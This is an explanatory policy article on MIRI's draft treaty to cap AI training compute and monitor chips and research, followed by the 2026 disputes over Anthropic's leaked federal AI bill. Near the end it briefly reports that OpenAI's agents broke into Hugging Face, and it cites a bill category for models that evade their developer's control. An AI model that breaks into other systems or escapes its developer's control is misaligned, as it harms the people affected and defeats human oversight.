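A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would forbid companies to train AI models above a certain size, which none of the American or European rules described so far does. It would also make it illegal to keep more than a small cluster of AI chips outside a monitored site. MIRI, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote the agreement for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. No government has adopted it, and MIRI says the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Critics accuse milder laws of banning hardware and mathematics, but that description fits this draft much better.

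### From an essay to a treaty

The idea became widely known in March 2023, when Time published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs, and to track every GPU sold. He wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years as training methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He considered an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters at all.

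Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling. In his most notorious line, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause.

Later that year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty that set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP (Miotti, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*). Countries would have had to ban developing, possessing or using AI systems above that amount. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so the treaty would have made it illegal to use. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have had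 to show that they followed safety rules, such as outside audits. The treaty had little detail on chips. Governments would have reported where large concentrations of them were and negotiated an inspection agency later.

### The limits on training

MIRI's draft uses Miotti's figure of 10^24 but adds detailed rules for enforcing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share human aims, and that solving this problem, called alignment, may take decades. The agreement would therefore have no end date.

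Article IV prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. For a run between those limits, the developer must first submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The run may use only training methods on an approved list. A technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

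An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It had the same thresholds, but a developer who received no response within 30 days could normally go ahead. The November draft dropped that rule, so an inspector can now stop a project by not responding.

Unlike Miotti's treaty, the draft lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many developers have published the weights, so nobody could recall every copy. The draft instead limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception.

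### The limits on chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if anyone can train in secret, so the draft also limits hardware. It measures a group of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be at a site that the government has declared to the technical body. The same rule applies to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total in 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

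The authors chose 16 partly by calculating how long a cheat would need. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and they assume that training uses half of that speed:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

These assumptions favour someone trying to cheat. At the slower useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, the same run would take about five years. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which also allows rough cost estimates for smaller amounts of compute.

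| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run | 7.3 days | $10,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of a finished model | 73 days | $100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 730 days | $1 million |

The hardware limit protects the 10^24 threshold much better than it protects the post-training threshold. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could take a powerful model with public weights and exceed the post-training threshold in about ten weeks.

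Countries would have 120 days to find their covered clusters and bring them under monitoring. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with inspectors inside. Owners of clusters with fewer than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to a larger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. They would still own the chips. The authors suggest that governments could offer to buy them, and say that the US government could also take them under its power to seize private property for public use, if it paid compensation.

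Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use or rerun some of the work the operator had declared. They could also slow the connections between chips, which would leave a cluster able to run existing models but poor at training new ones. If inspectors couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

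The draft also calls for monitoring chip factories, starting with the production of the processors and their memory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. The United States and China could also agree to cap the world's yearly output, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty.

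### Enforcement

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But because of the consensus rule, either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum.

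If a country broke the rules, others could impose sanctions or visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows them to sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centre by military force. The attacking country doesn't need the council's approval first, but it must act proportionately, explain its purpose in public and stop once the threat is gone.

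All this could apply to countries that never signed. Members agree under the draft not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a non-member has made no such promise and might well retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already use force this way, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that spelling out the conditions makes abuse less likely. Their rules are more careful than Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes, but the danger Vice complained about remains if the target has nuclear weapons.

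A member could leave with a year's notice, but before leaving it would have to give up or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

### Who would notice

A home user probably wouldn't notice the limits on training and clusters. Going by TPP, the export rules' measure of processing power, a user would need 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. One card running continuously at the efficiency the authors assume would need almost a year to reach 10^22 FLOP.

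The treaty might affect university laboratories considerably. MIRI describes the limit, 16 H100-equivalents, as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, so a single standard server with eight B200s exceeds the limit. Chips in the same building count together, so research groups with one server each could jointly own a covered cluster. Moving the machines would be a nuisance, but the approval rule would do more harm to research, because a French doctoral student with a $10,000 experiment would need American and Chinese inspectors to visit the site and sign a form.

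Start-ups that build products on existing models could mostly continue. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so a company could train it on about four billion tokens, or roughly three billion words, before it needed permission. A start-up could not train a competitive general-purpose model, because the legal maximum is a million dollars of computing.

Developers of models near the frontier would lose the most. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights it published. Both companies could keep offering these models but could not legally repeat the training. The training limit favours established companies more than any other measure discussed here, because they could keep selling large models trained before the agreement took effect, while newcomers could never train one as large. Published weights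 would reduce this advantage, but most of the best American models are closed.

### Why the authors set the line so low

MIRI says it would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. But developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and by then a sufficiently dangerous model might be impossible to contain. Researchers can predict how a model's error falls as compute grows, but they can't reliably predict from that error whether the model will have abilities such as doing AI research unaided. Their predictions also depend on data and training methods staying the same, but both are improving quickly.

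Nobody knows how much compute building a superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where a sensible driver would brake. The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes that disaster lies ahead. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is enough reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the next doubling of compute would be the dangerous one.

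The authors chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because models trained with around that much compute have so far seemed harmless, and because that level leaves some room for better methods. Uncertainty alone would not lead to this figure, since the same argument would support 10^23 or 10^22. The authors estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching R1 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year after its release and 4.4 × 10^23 after two years, which is below the cap. A cap on compute alone would therefore only slow progress, and the draft has separate articles that restrict AI research.

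The authors acknowledge that their plan gives up useful AI abilities, costs industry and investors money, and surrenders America's lead in the field. They add that inspections might leak secrets and that some of the powers governments gained could help an authoritarian ruler. They also say that their numbers are guesses and that bans are usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology, but they consider superintelligence an exception.

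### The case against the cap

A reader who commented on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the cap is a tenth of the threshold in European law and a hundredth of the one in California law. Those thresholds, however, trigger only duties such as testing and disclosure. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than on the basis of a safety analysis. A co-author replied that MIRI had focused largely on the safety analysis and hoped this would help regulators who are setting thresholds now.

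The difference in purpose explains some of the gap. European officials want to identify models that need closer scrutiny, whereas MIRI wants to stop development before a dangerous model exists, so it can't wait for frontier models to reach the threshold. But a mistake does far more harm under a prohibition. If a harmless model exceeds the European threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but the draft treaty would end the project. Hooker's complaint that compute is a poor guide to danger therefore matters more for the draft than for any of the laws she was writing about.

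Other critics object that the cap would deprive people of useful models. MIRI replies that existing systems would keep running and that specialised work in medicine or transport could get an exception. This would protect the benefits people already have, but it would do much less to secure the benefits of better general-purpose models, because a model that helps with medicine, law and programming doesn't fit an exception for any one of them. Some people who worry about superintelligence as much as MIRI does also think a long freeze would slow alignment research, since scientists learn more from studying capable models than weak ones. The draft allows larger training runs for safety evaluations, so the effect on research would depend on how readily two rival governments approved them.

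The freeze also does little about abilities that models already have. The June 2026 dispute over Fable concerned what a finished model could do for hackers, and a limit on new training would not have changed that. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up work on superintelligence, but warned that if this changed, governments would also have to supervise how people used models. Such monitoring would be far more intrusive.

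The draft gives governments a great deal of power. Inspectors could see training data that includes medical records or trade secrets, although they couldn't take copies away. The version on the book's website gave authority to a council of 15 countries, ten of them elected. Under the November text, two governments would initially decide who in the world is allowed to train a medium-sized model.

The treaty's proponents reply that the alternative is worse, because the first controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That argument works only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting real surveillance now to avoid a distant danger. The proponents also note that American meat plants can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present,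 but those inspectors work for the plant's own government and don't decide what the plant may invent.

The strength of the futility claim depends heavily on the size of the cluster. Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a small city and their power lines are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues expect governments to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100, although Article V of their draft treaty sets a deadline of 120 days. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary office.

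MIRI admits that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably, but argues that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice. A violator could shorten the run by linking several hidden clusters. Ten of them could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, though ordinary internet connections would slow the work considerably. The draft forbids both such links and research on better ways to train across scattered sites. The treaty would probably stop anyone from secretly building a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 38 times the capped amount, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody slightly exceeded the cap.

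### How far it bans hardware

Even this draft would let people keep small numbers of chips at home or at work, let companies own as many as they liked at monitored sites, and let inspected factories go on making them, so "banning hardware" is too broad a description of its rule for private owners. The draft does ban *unmonitored* hardware above a fairly low limit. A laboratory that kept three eight-chip H100 servers in an unmonitored basement would break the rules even if it used them only to forecast the weather. No American export rule goes that far, because they restrict sales and services and leave an American owner free to keep his chips wherever he likes.

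The claim that the limits ban hardware is more accurate for countries outside the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology, introduced around 2011, or better. That covers the main processor in nearly every new laptop and phone, so a country that refused to sign could run short of ordinary computers.

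Loose drafting makes the problem worse. The definition of an "AI chip" includes GPUs and the small AI processors now common in phones, and Article V requires 14 days' notice and official approval for "any planned transfer" of AI chips. Read literally, this would apply to someone selling a used graphics card. That clearly isn't the intent, since the stated aim is to spare hobbyists and the exact definition would be left to an annex. But the annex doesn't exist yet, and it would determine whether the claim that the limits ban hardware was true for millions of people or for a few thousand institutions.

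Article IV limits the amount of arithmetic in a training run, so Ben Horowitz's complaint about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" describes it almost exactly, though it was a poor description of California's SB 1047. Above 10^24 operations, a developer of a general-purpose model couldn't get permission by testing it, insuring it or keeping it locked in a laboratory. Article IV doesn't stop anyone from working out a better training method on paper and publishing it, which is why the draft has separate articles on research.

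## A draft treaty's limits on AI research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement defines research that would be forbidden even if the researcher never trained a large model, and Article IX sets out how governments would enforce the restrictions. Someone could break these rules with pencil and paper, so they come much closer to regulating mathematics than any limit on chips or training runs does.

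### What the draft restricts

Scher and colleagues confine Article VIII to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs;
- ways of training a model on scattered computers outside monitored sites, or of evading the compute thresholds;
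- better ways of manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last of these matters to the authors partly because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

A Research Controls division would sort this work into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue with controlled research, but their government would monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would be illegal in every member country. Governments also couldn't assist or share it, so they couldn't fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Read literally, the ban on sharing applies to governments, not professors. But each government must prevent prohibited research at home, and Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic enforcement could start with publication and funding.

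The draft treaty would still allow work on particular applications if it doesn't advance AI's general abilities. It encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks, so a hospital could keep improving a program that finds tumours in scans.

The version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. Its *Article VIII* covers any improvement to frontier methods that raises a model's abilities or the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use", however small the gain. A way to run an existing chatbot on less electricity would count. The article also covers training methods for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for applications. The book itself also proposes making it illegal to continue "publishing research into more efficient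 and powerful AI techniques", as quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, which calls the book's remedies draconian.

### Why a compute cap needs research limits

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They propose it because a cap on training compute counts operations, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as they estimate, a run at the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would after three years produce a model that today would take

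10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well above the European Union's threshold and about 70% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year, but they would also have to shrink the largest cluster that people may keep unmonitored, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one after three years. That is less than two RTX 4090 gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their research limits are partly meant to keep the hardware limits from applying to ordinary people. Anyone who objects to both kinds of limit has to say which one they would give up first, or argue that the danger justifies neither.

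Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A kind of AI that didn't rely on deep learning might need so few chips that the cap would be useless.

The threefold figure may be too low. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to reproduce an ability another developer's model already has might fall 60-fold a year. Catching up in this way is usually easier than reaching the ability first, partly because developers can train on the leader's outputs. At 60-fold, a run at the cap would match one of 6 × 10^25 FLOP after one year.

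Other evidence suggests a cap would hold up better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of the drafters, cites a finding that several of the most important innovations benefit small and large training runs differently. If they help large runs most, progress under a cap would be slower than the historical rate.

Whether a pause needs research limits depends on how long it is supposed to last. A cap on compute alone could do a lot for two years. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after ten years the same cap would allow the equivalent of 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP, about 1,500 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so it needs research limits, though supporters of a shorter pause might be able to do without them.

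### A paper on faster optimisation

Optimisation means searching for the values that make some quantity as small as possible. In training, the developer wants the weights that give the smallest prediction error, and the simplest method repeats one step:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a mathematician trying to improve railway timetables proves that a different rule reaches the same accuracy in half as many steps for a broad class of problems. Her paper never mentions AI. If the rule worked equally well on language models, it would halve the compute needed to train them, which equals about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold rate.

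The November text restricts research according to its effects, so neither her subject nor her intentions would protect her. Her work would be allowed only if halving the compute didn't count as a "dramatic" reduction, and the text sets no numerical threshold. The commentary on the article is stricter than the article, because it says the prohibition should cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Under the book's version, research that produced even a 1% gain would be covered. The exemption for applications might not help her either. She could probably publish a better timetable, but the theorem behind it is general.

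Nobody could tell from the proof alone whether the rule would work on a language model. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A mathematical technique can also prove useful for AI long after it is developed. In late 2024 researchers published an optimisation method called Muon online, and a few months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it needed only about half the compute of the usual method. Muon relies on a way of calculating with matrices that dates from the 1930s, which no reviewer then or for decades afterwards could have classified as AI research.

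The exemption for applications could also let through research that the treaty is meant to stop. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* blames a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer, for starting the race to build large language models. The main tests in that paper were translations from English into German and French, so a reviewer might well have approved it as work on a specific application.

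The Research Controls division would decide the mathematician's case. Each member country would have a representative there, and the United States or China could veto the outcome. She could ask the division whether the rules covered her work, but the draft sets no deadline for its answer and gives her no right of appeal. Scher's later paper considers requiring researchers to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Registration would be little use to her, since she can't register a theorem before she has found it. Both requirements would also apply only to people and organisations likely to do restricted research, which might not include a specialist in timetables.

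So she might not learn that her work was restricted until she had published it and somebody else had tried the rule on a language model. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could then immediately widen the definition of restricted research for up to 30 days. A longer change would need approval from the United States and China. Article IX requires each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", but it doesn't guarantee that people who report them won't be punished.

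Even if her paper stayed public, a developer couldn't use the rule in any run above 10^22 FLOP until officials added it to the list of approved methods. A milder treaty could keep that list and let her publish. That would protect mathematics far better, but anyone with a hidden cluster could then use the new rule, which is MIRI's main worry.

### Boundaries and the First Amendment

Scher and colleagues answer the complaint about vague boundaries by pointing to nuclear secrecy, where an American agency routinely decides what counts as Restricted Data. But nuclear officials have a fairly definite subject, such as the design of a bomb or the production of plutonium, while optimisation is useful in almost every field. One reader suggested banning any system that still worked well after other researchers applied it to a different field. That test would also ban the mathematician's rule, because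 good mathematics works in many fields.

One of the drafters told that reader that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII, and Scher's 2026 paper on enforcement deliberately leaves open which research to restrict. It is hard to judge whether such a ban is narrow until someone specifies what it covers.

In the United States, requiring the mathematician to get an official's approval before publishing equations would be a prior restraint. A treaty wouldn't override the First Amendment, since the leading opinion in a 1957 Supreme Court case held that no treaty can free the government from the Constitution. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional remains unresolved, because the *Progressive* case ended before a higher court could rule on it. The government would argue that preventing human extinction is as compelling an interest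 as any. But it would still have to show a link between that danger and one paper on optimisation, whereas the *Progressive* article at least described a weapon.

Some of the draft's other precedents could be used against it. It cites the old export controls on encryption, which led to the *Bernstein* and *Junger* lawsuits, and the deemed-export rules, which exclude published research. The draft also gives the division wide discretion and sets it no deadlines, two features that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. Congress could fix those defects by writing clear criteria and judicial review of each refusal into the law that implements the treaty. Cutting off federal grants would be legally easier than banning publication, but it wouldn't stop a company or a mathematician who needs no grant.

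### Safety research and repeated discoveries

Critics also fear that Article VIII would block AI safety research, because the same method can improve both a model's safety and its abilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful. It might well have counted under the draft as a method that significantly raises a model's abilities.

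Article VIII does not exempt safety research, though the division could treat it as controlled and let it continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues say that one condition for ending the halt could be a strong alignment field with years of success. Prohibiting too much safety research could therefore prolong the halt.

Banning one researcher's paper doesn't stop another from finding the same result. By 1974 mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret, but American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977.

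Scher would reply that far fewer people would be looking. He informally estimates that a credible legal ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, researchers putting in a tenth of the effort would need ten years to achieve what now takes one. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas first, but it could still be large. The academics who rediscovered GCHQ's results also didn't risk prison for their work, as researchers defying a ban would.

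### Policing people who think and write

A ban on research is harder to enforce than a cap on training because there may be no equipment to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. That much computing costs about $1,000 at MIRI's prices and is well below every limit in the draft, and a theorem needs none. MIRI concedes on its website, in the defence of a research ban that accompanies the book, that no law can stop AI scientists from thinking.

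Article IX therefore relies on watching people. Governments would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and set penalties that deter restricted work. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, monitor where they are employed and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* would also allow officials to monitor researchers' "whereabouts".

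The penalties are carelessly drafted. Article IX requires governments to punish "restricted" research, a term that in Article VIII includes the controlled research scientists are supposed to be free to continue. Scher and colleagues cite fines and imprisonment under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

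They argue that the number of people to watch is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Watching these people may be enough to prevent another frontier laboratory from forming, but it wouldn't cover the mathematician, who belongs to neither group. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

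Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban, including lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' work computers. He rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects, and notes that scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. He also lists reviewing the code used for training at monitored sites. This seems much less intrusive than following researchers around, because officials would look for a new method only when somebody tried to use it on a large scale.

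The intrusion would grow if AI systems took over more of the research. Officials would then have to stop people from asking an existing model to invent better algorithms, and Scher considers scanning all user prompts to monitored models and the replies. AI companies already scan for some forbidden uses, but extending this to algorithm research could bring a student's questions about optimisation to an inspector's attention. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that some of his options may prove undesirable.

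### What companies already withhold

AI companies have withheld models and methods for years without any law requiring it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full weights because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news and spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had trained their own copy from what OpenAI had published about the method, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

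When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it sold access to the model but kept its size, training data and methods secret, citing both competition and safety. Leading American companies now commonly withhold such details, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published detailed technical reports. Companies also limit who can use some models. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5 only to selected customers. Scher thinks that if frontier laboratories kept their methods from leaking, outsiders would have to rely on open research that is perhaps several months behind.

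A company's secrecy about its own work raises no First Amendment problem, because the Constitution restrains governments. The company can also later release what it withheld, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But a company that hides a better training method usually keeps using it, so its secrecy slows competitors without slowing its own progress. The draft treaty would forbid the company from developing the method even in private.

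Scher and colleagues cite one case in which scientists agreed to restrict the research itself. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly harmful pathogens. Those experiments needed a laboratory and living organisms, so a biologist could follow the guidelines and still publish any theory.

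## The 2026 disputes over a federal threshold and a slowdown

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic privately offered Congress a draft law for the developers of the largest AI models. The draft set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's treaty, but did not cap training. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October. The arguments that followed were mostly about which companies the law would cover and how dangerous a model would have to be before the government could stop it.

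### The leaked draft

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the results and let outside evaluators review them periodically. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

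Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its earlier proposals in the form of a bill. Anthropic (2026) had published those proposals in June as its Advanced AI Framework. The framework covers a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
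- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the second condition to the framework but doesn't say whether the bill includes it. The bill probably does, since Cimino called it a translation of the framework. The effect on start-ups depends almost entirely on that condition.

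According to CNA, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

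Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that criminals used for fraud. The objection goes a little too far, because the duties to test and disclose would apply to any covered model, and Cimino said developers would remain liable for the harm they caused. The bill's threshold isn't unusual. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the American bills it compared defined catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

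Cimino defended the numbers by saying Anthropic had copied them from California's SB 53. But that law uses them to decide which risks a company must write about, while the draft uses them to decide when a judge may stop a model. A high threshold does little harm in the first case, since a company that thinks about catastrophes will probably notice smaller dangers too. In the second, it could prevent the government from acting until a disaster counted as imminent. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

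Several people who favour regulation disliked the draft for this reason. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, noted that the department would have to explain why nothing short of a suspension would work, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He thought the draft would leave Americans less protected than existing law, partly because it seemed to stop states from ordering their own suspensions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from that summer with a stronger emergency shutdown power. He said that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit such a power if they didn't trust the president to use it fairly.

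Anthropic had reason for such distrust after the export order in June, which the government issued without publishing evidence or getting a judge's approval. The draft would have made the Commerce Department go to court first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, instead wanted the model taken down at once, with a quick court challenge afterwards. The draft might not have prevented another such order, because Cimino said it left the government's export controls in place.

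The draft would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under Anthropic's own framework, Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet this condition, and Cimino promised to revise that part.

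### Whether the line would reach start-ups

David Sacks, who chairs the council of science advisers to which Andreessen belongs, attacked the draft from the other side. On 17 October he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

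Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP will not stay expensive. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of that size will cost roughly $1 million to $1.7 million in six years, and thousands of companies could afford one. The bill would do roughly what he fears if compute were its only condition.

Under the framework's second condition, however, a start-up that trained a model at 10^26 FLOP and earned $20 million a year would be exempt, because its revenue would have to grow 25-fold before the law applied. The law would also cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, but a company with that much money can afford to write a safety report. Sacks's objection would be stronger if it concerned the phrase "AI-derived revenue". As ordinary software companies add AI to their products, more of their sales may count, and an accounting-software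 firm that trained its own model could fall under rules meant for OpenAI, though such a firm would still be a big company.

Fixed costs do favour large firms, and Anthropic's own statements weaken its defence on this point. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A rule that requires everyone to do what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic little. Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that the company tries very hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies, as quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). An exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue is consistent with that for start-ups, but it does less for a new rival that has just grown past the limit.

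### Most Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language report by 凤凰网, sets out his argument that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, so a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss powerful models. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June it had recommended 10^25.

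McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than they did. He couldn't check this, since laboratories keep their training compute secret. He also said that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This claim is hard to assess for the same reason, and McCandlish had no access to OpenAI's figures.

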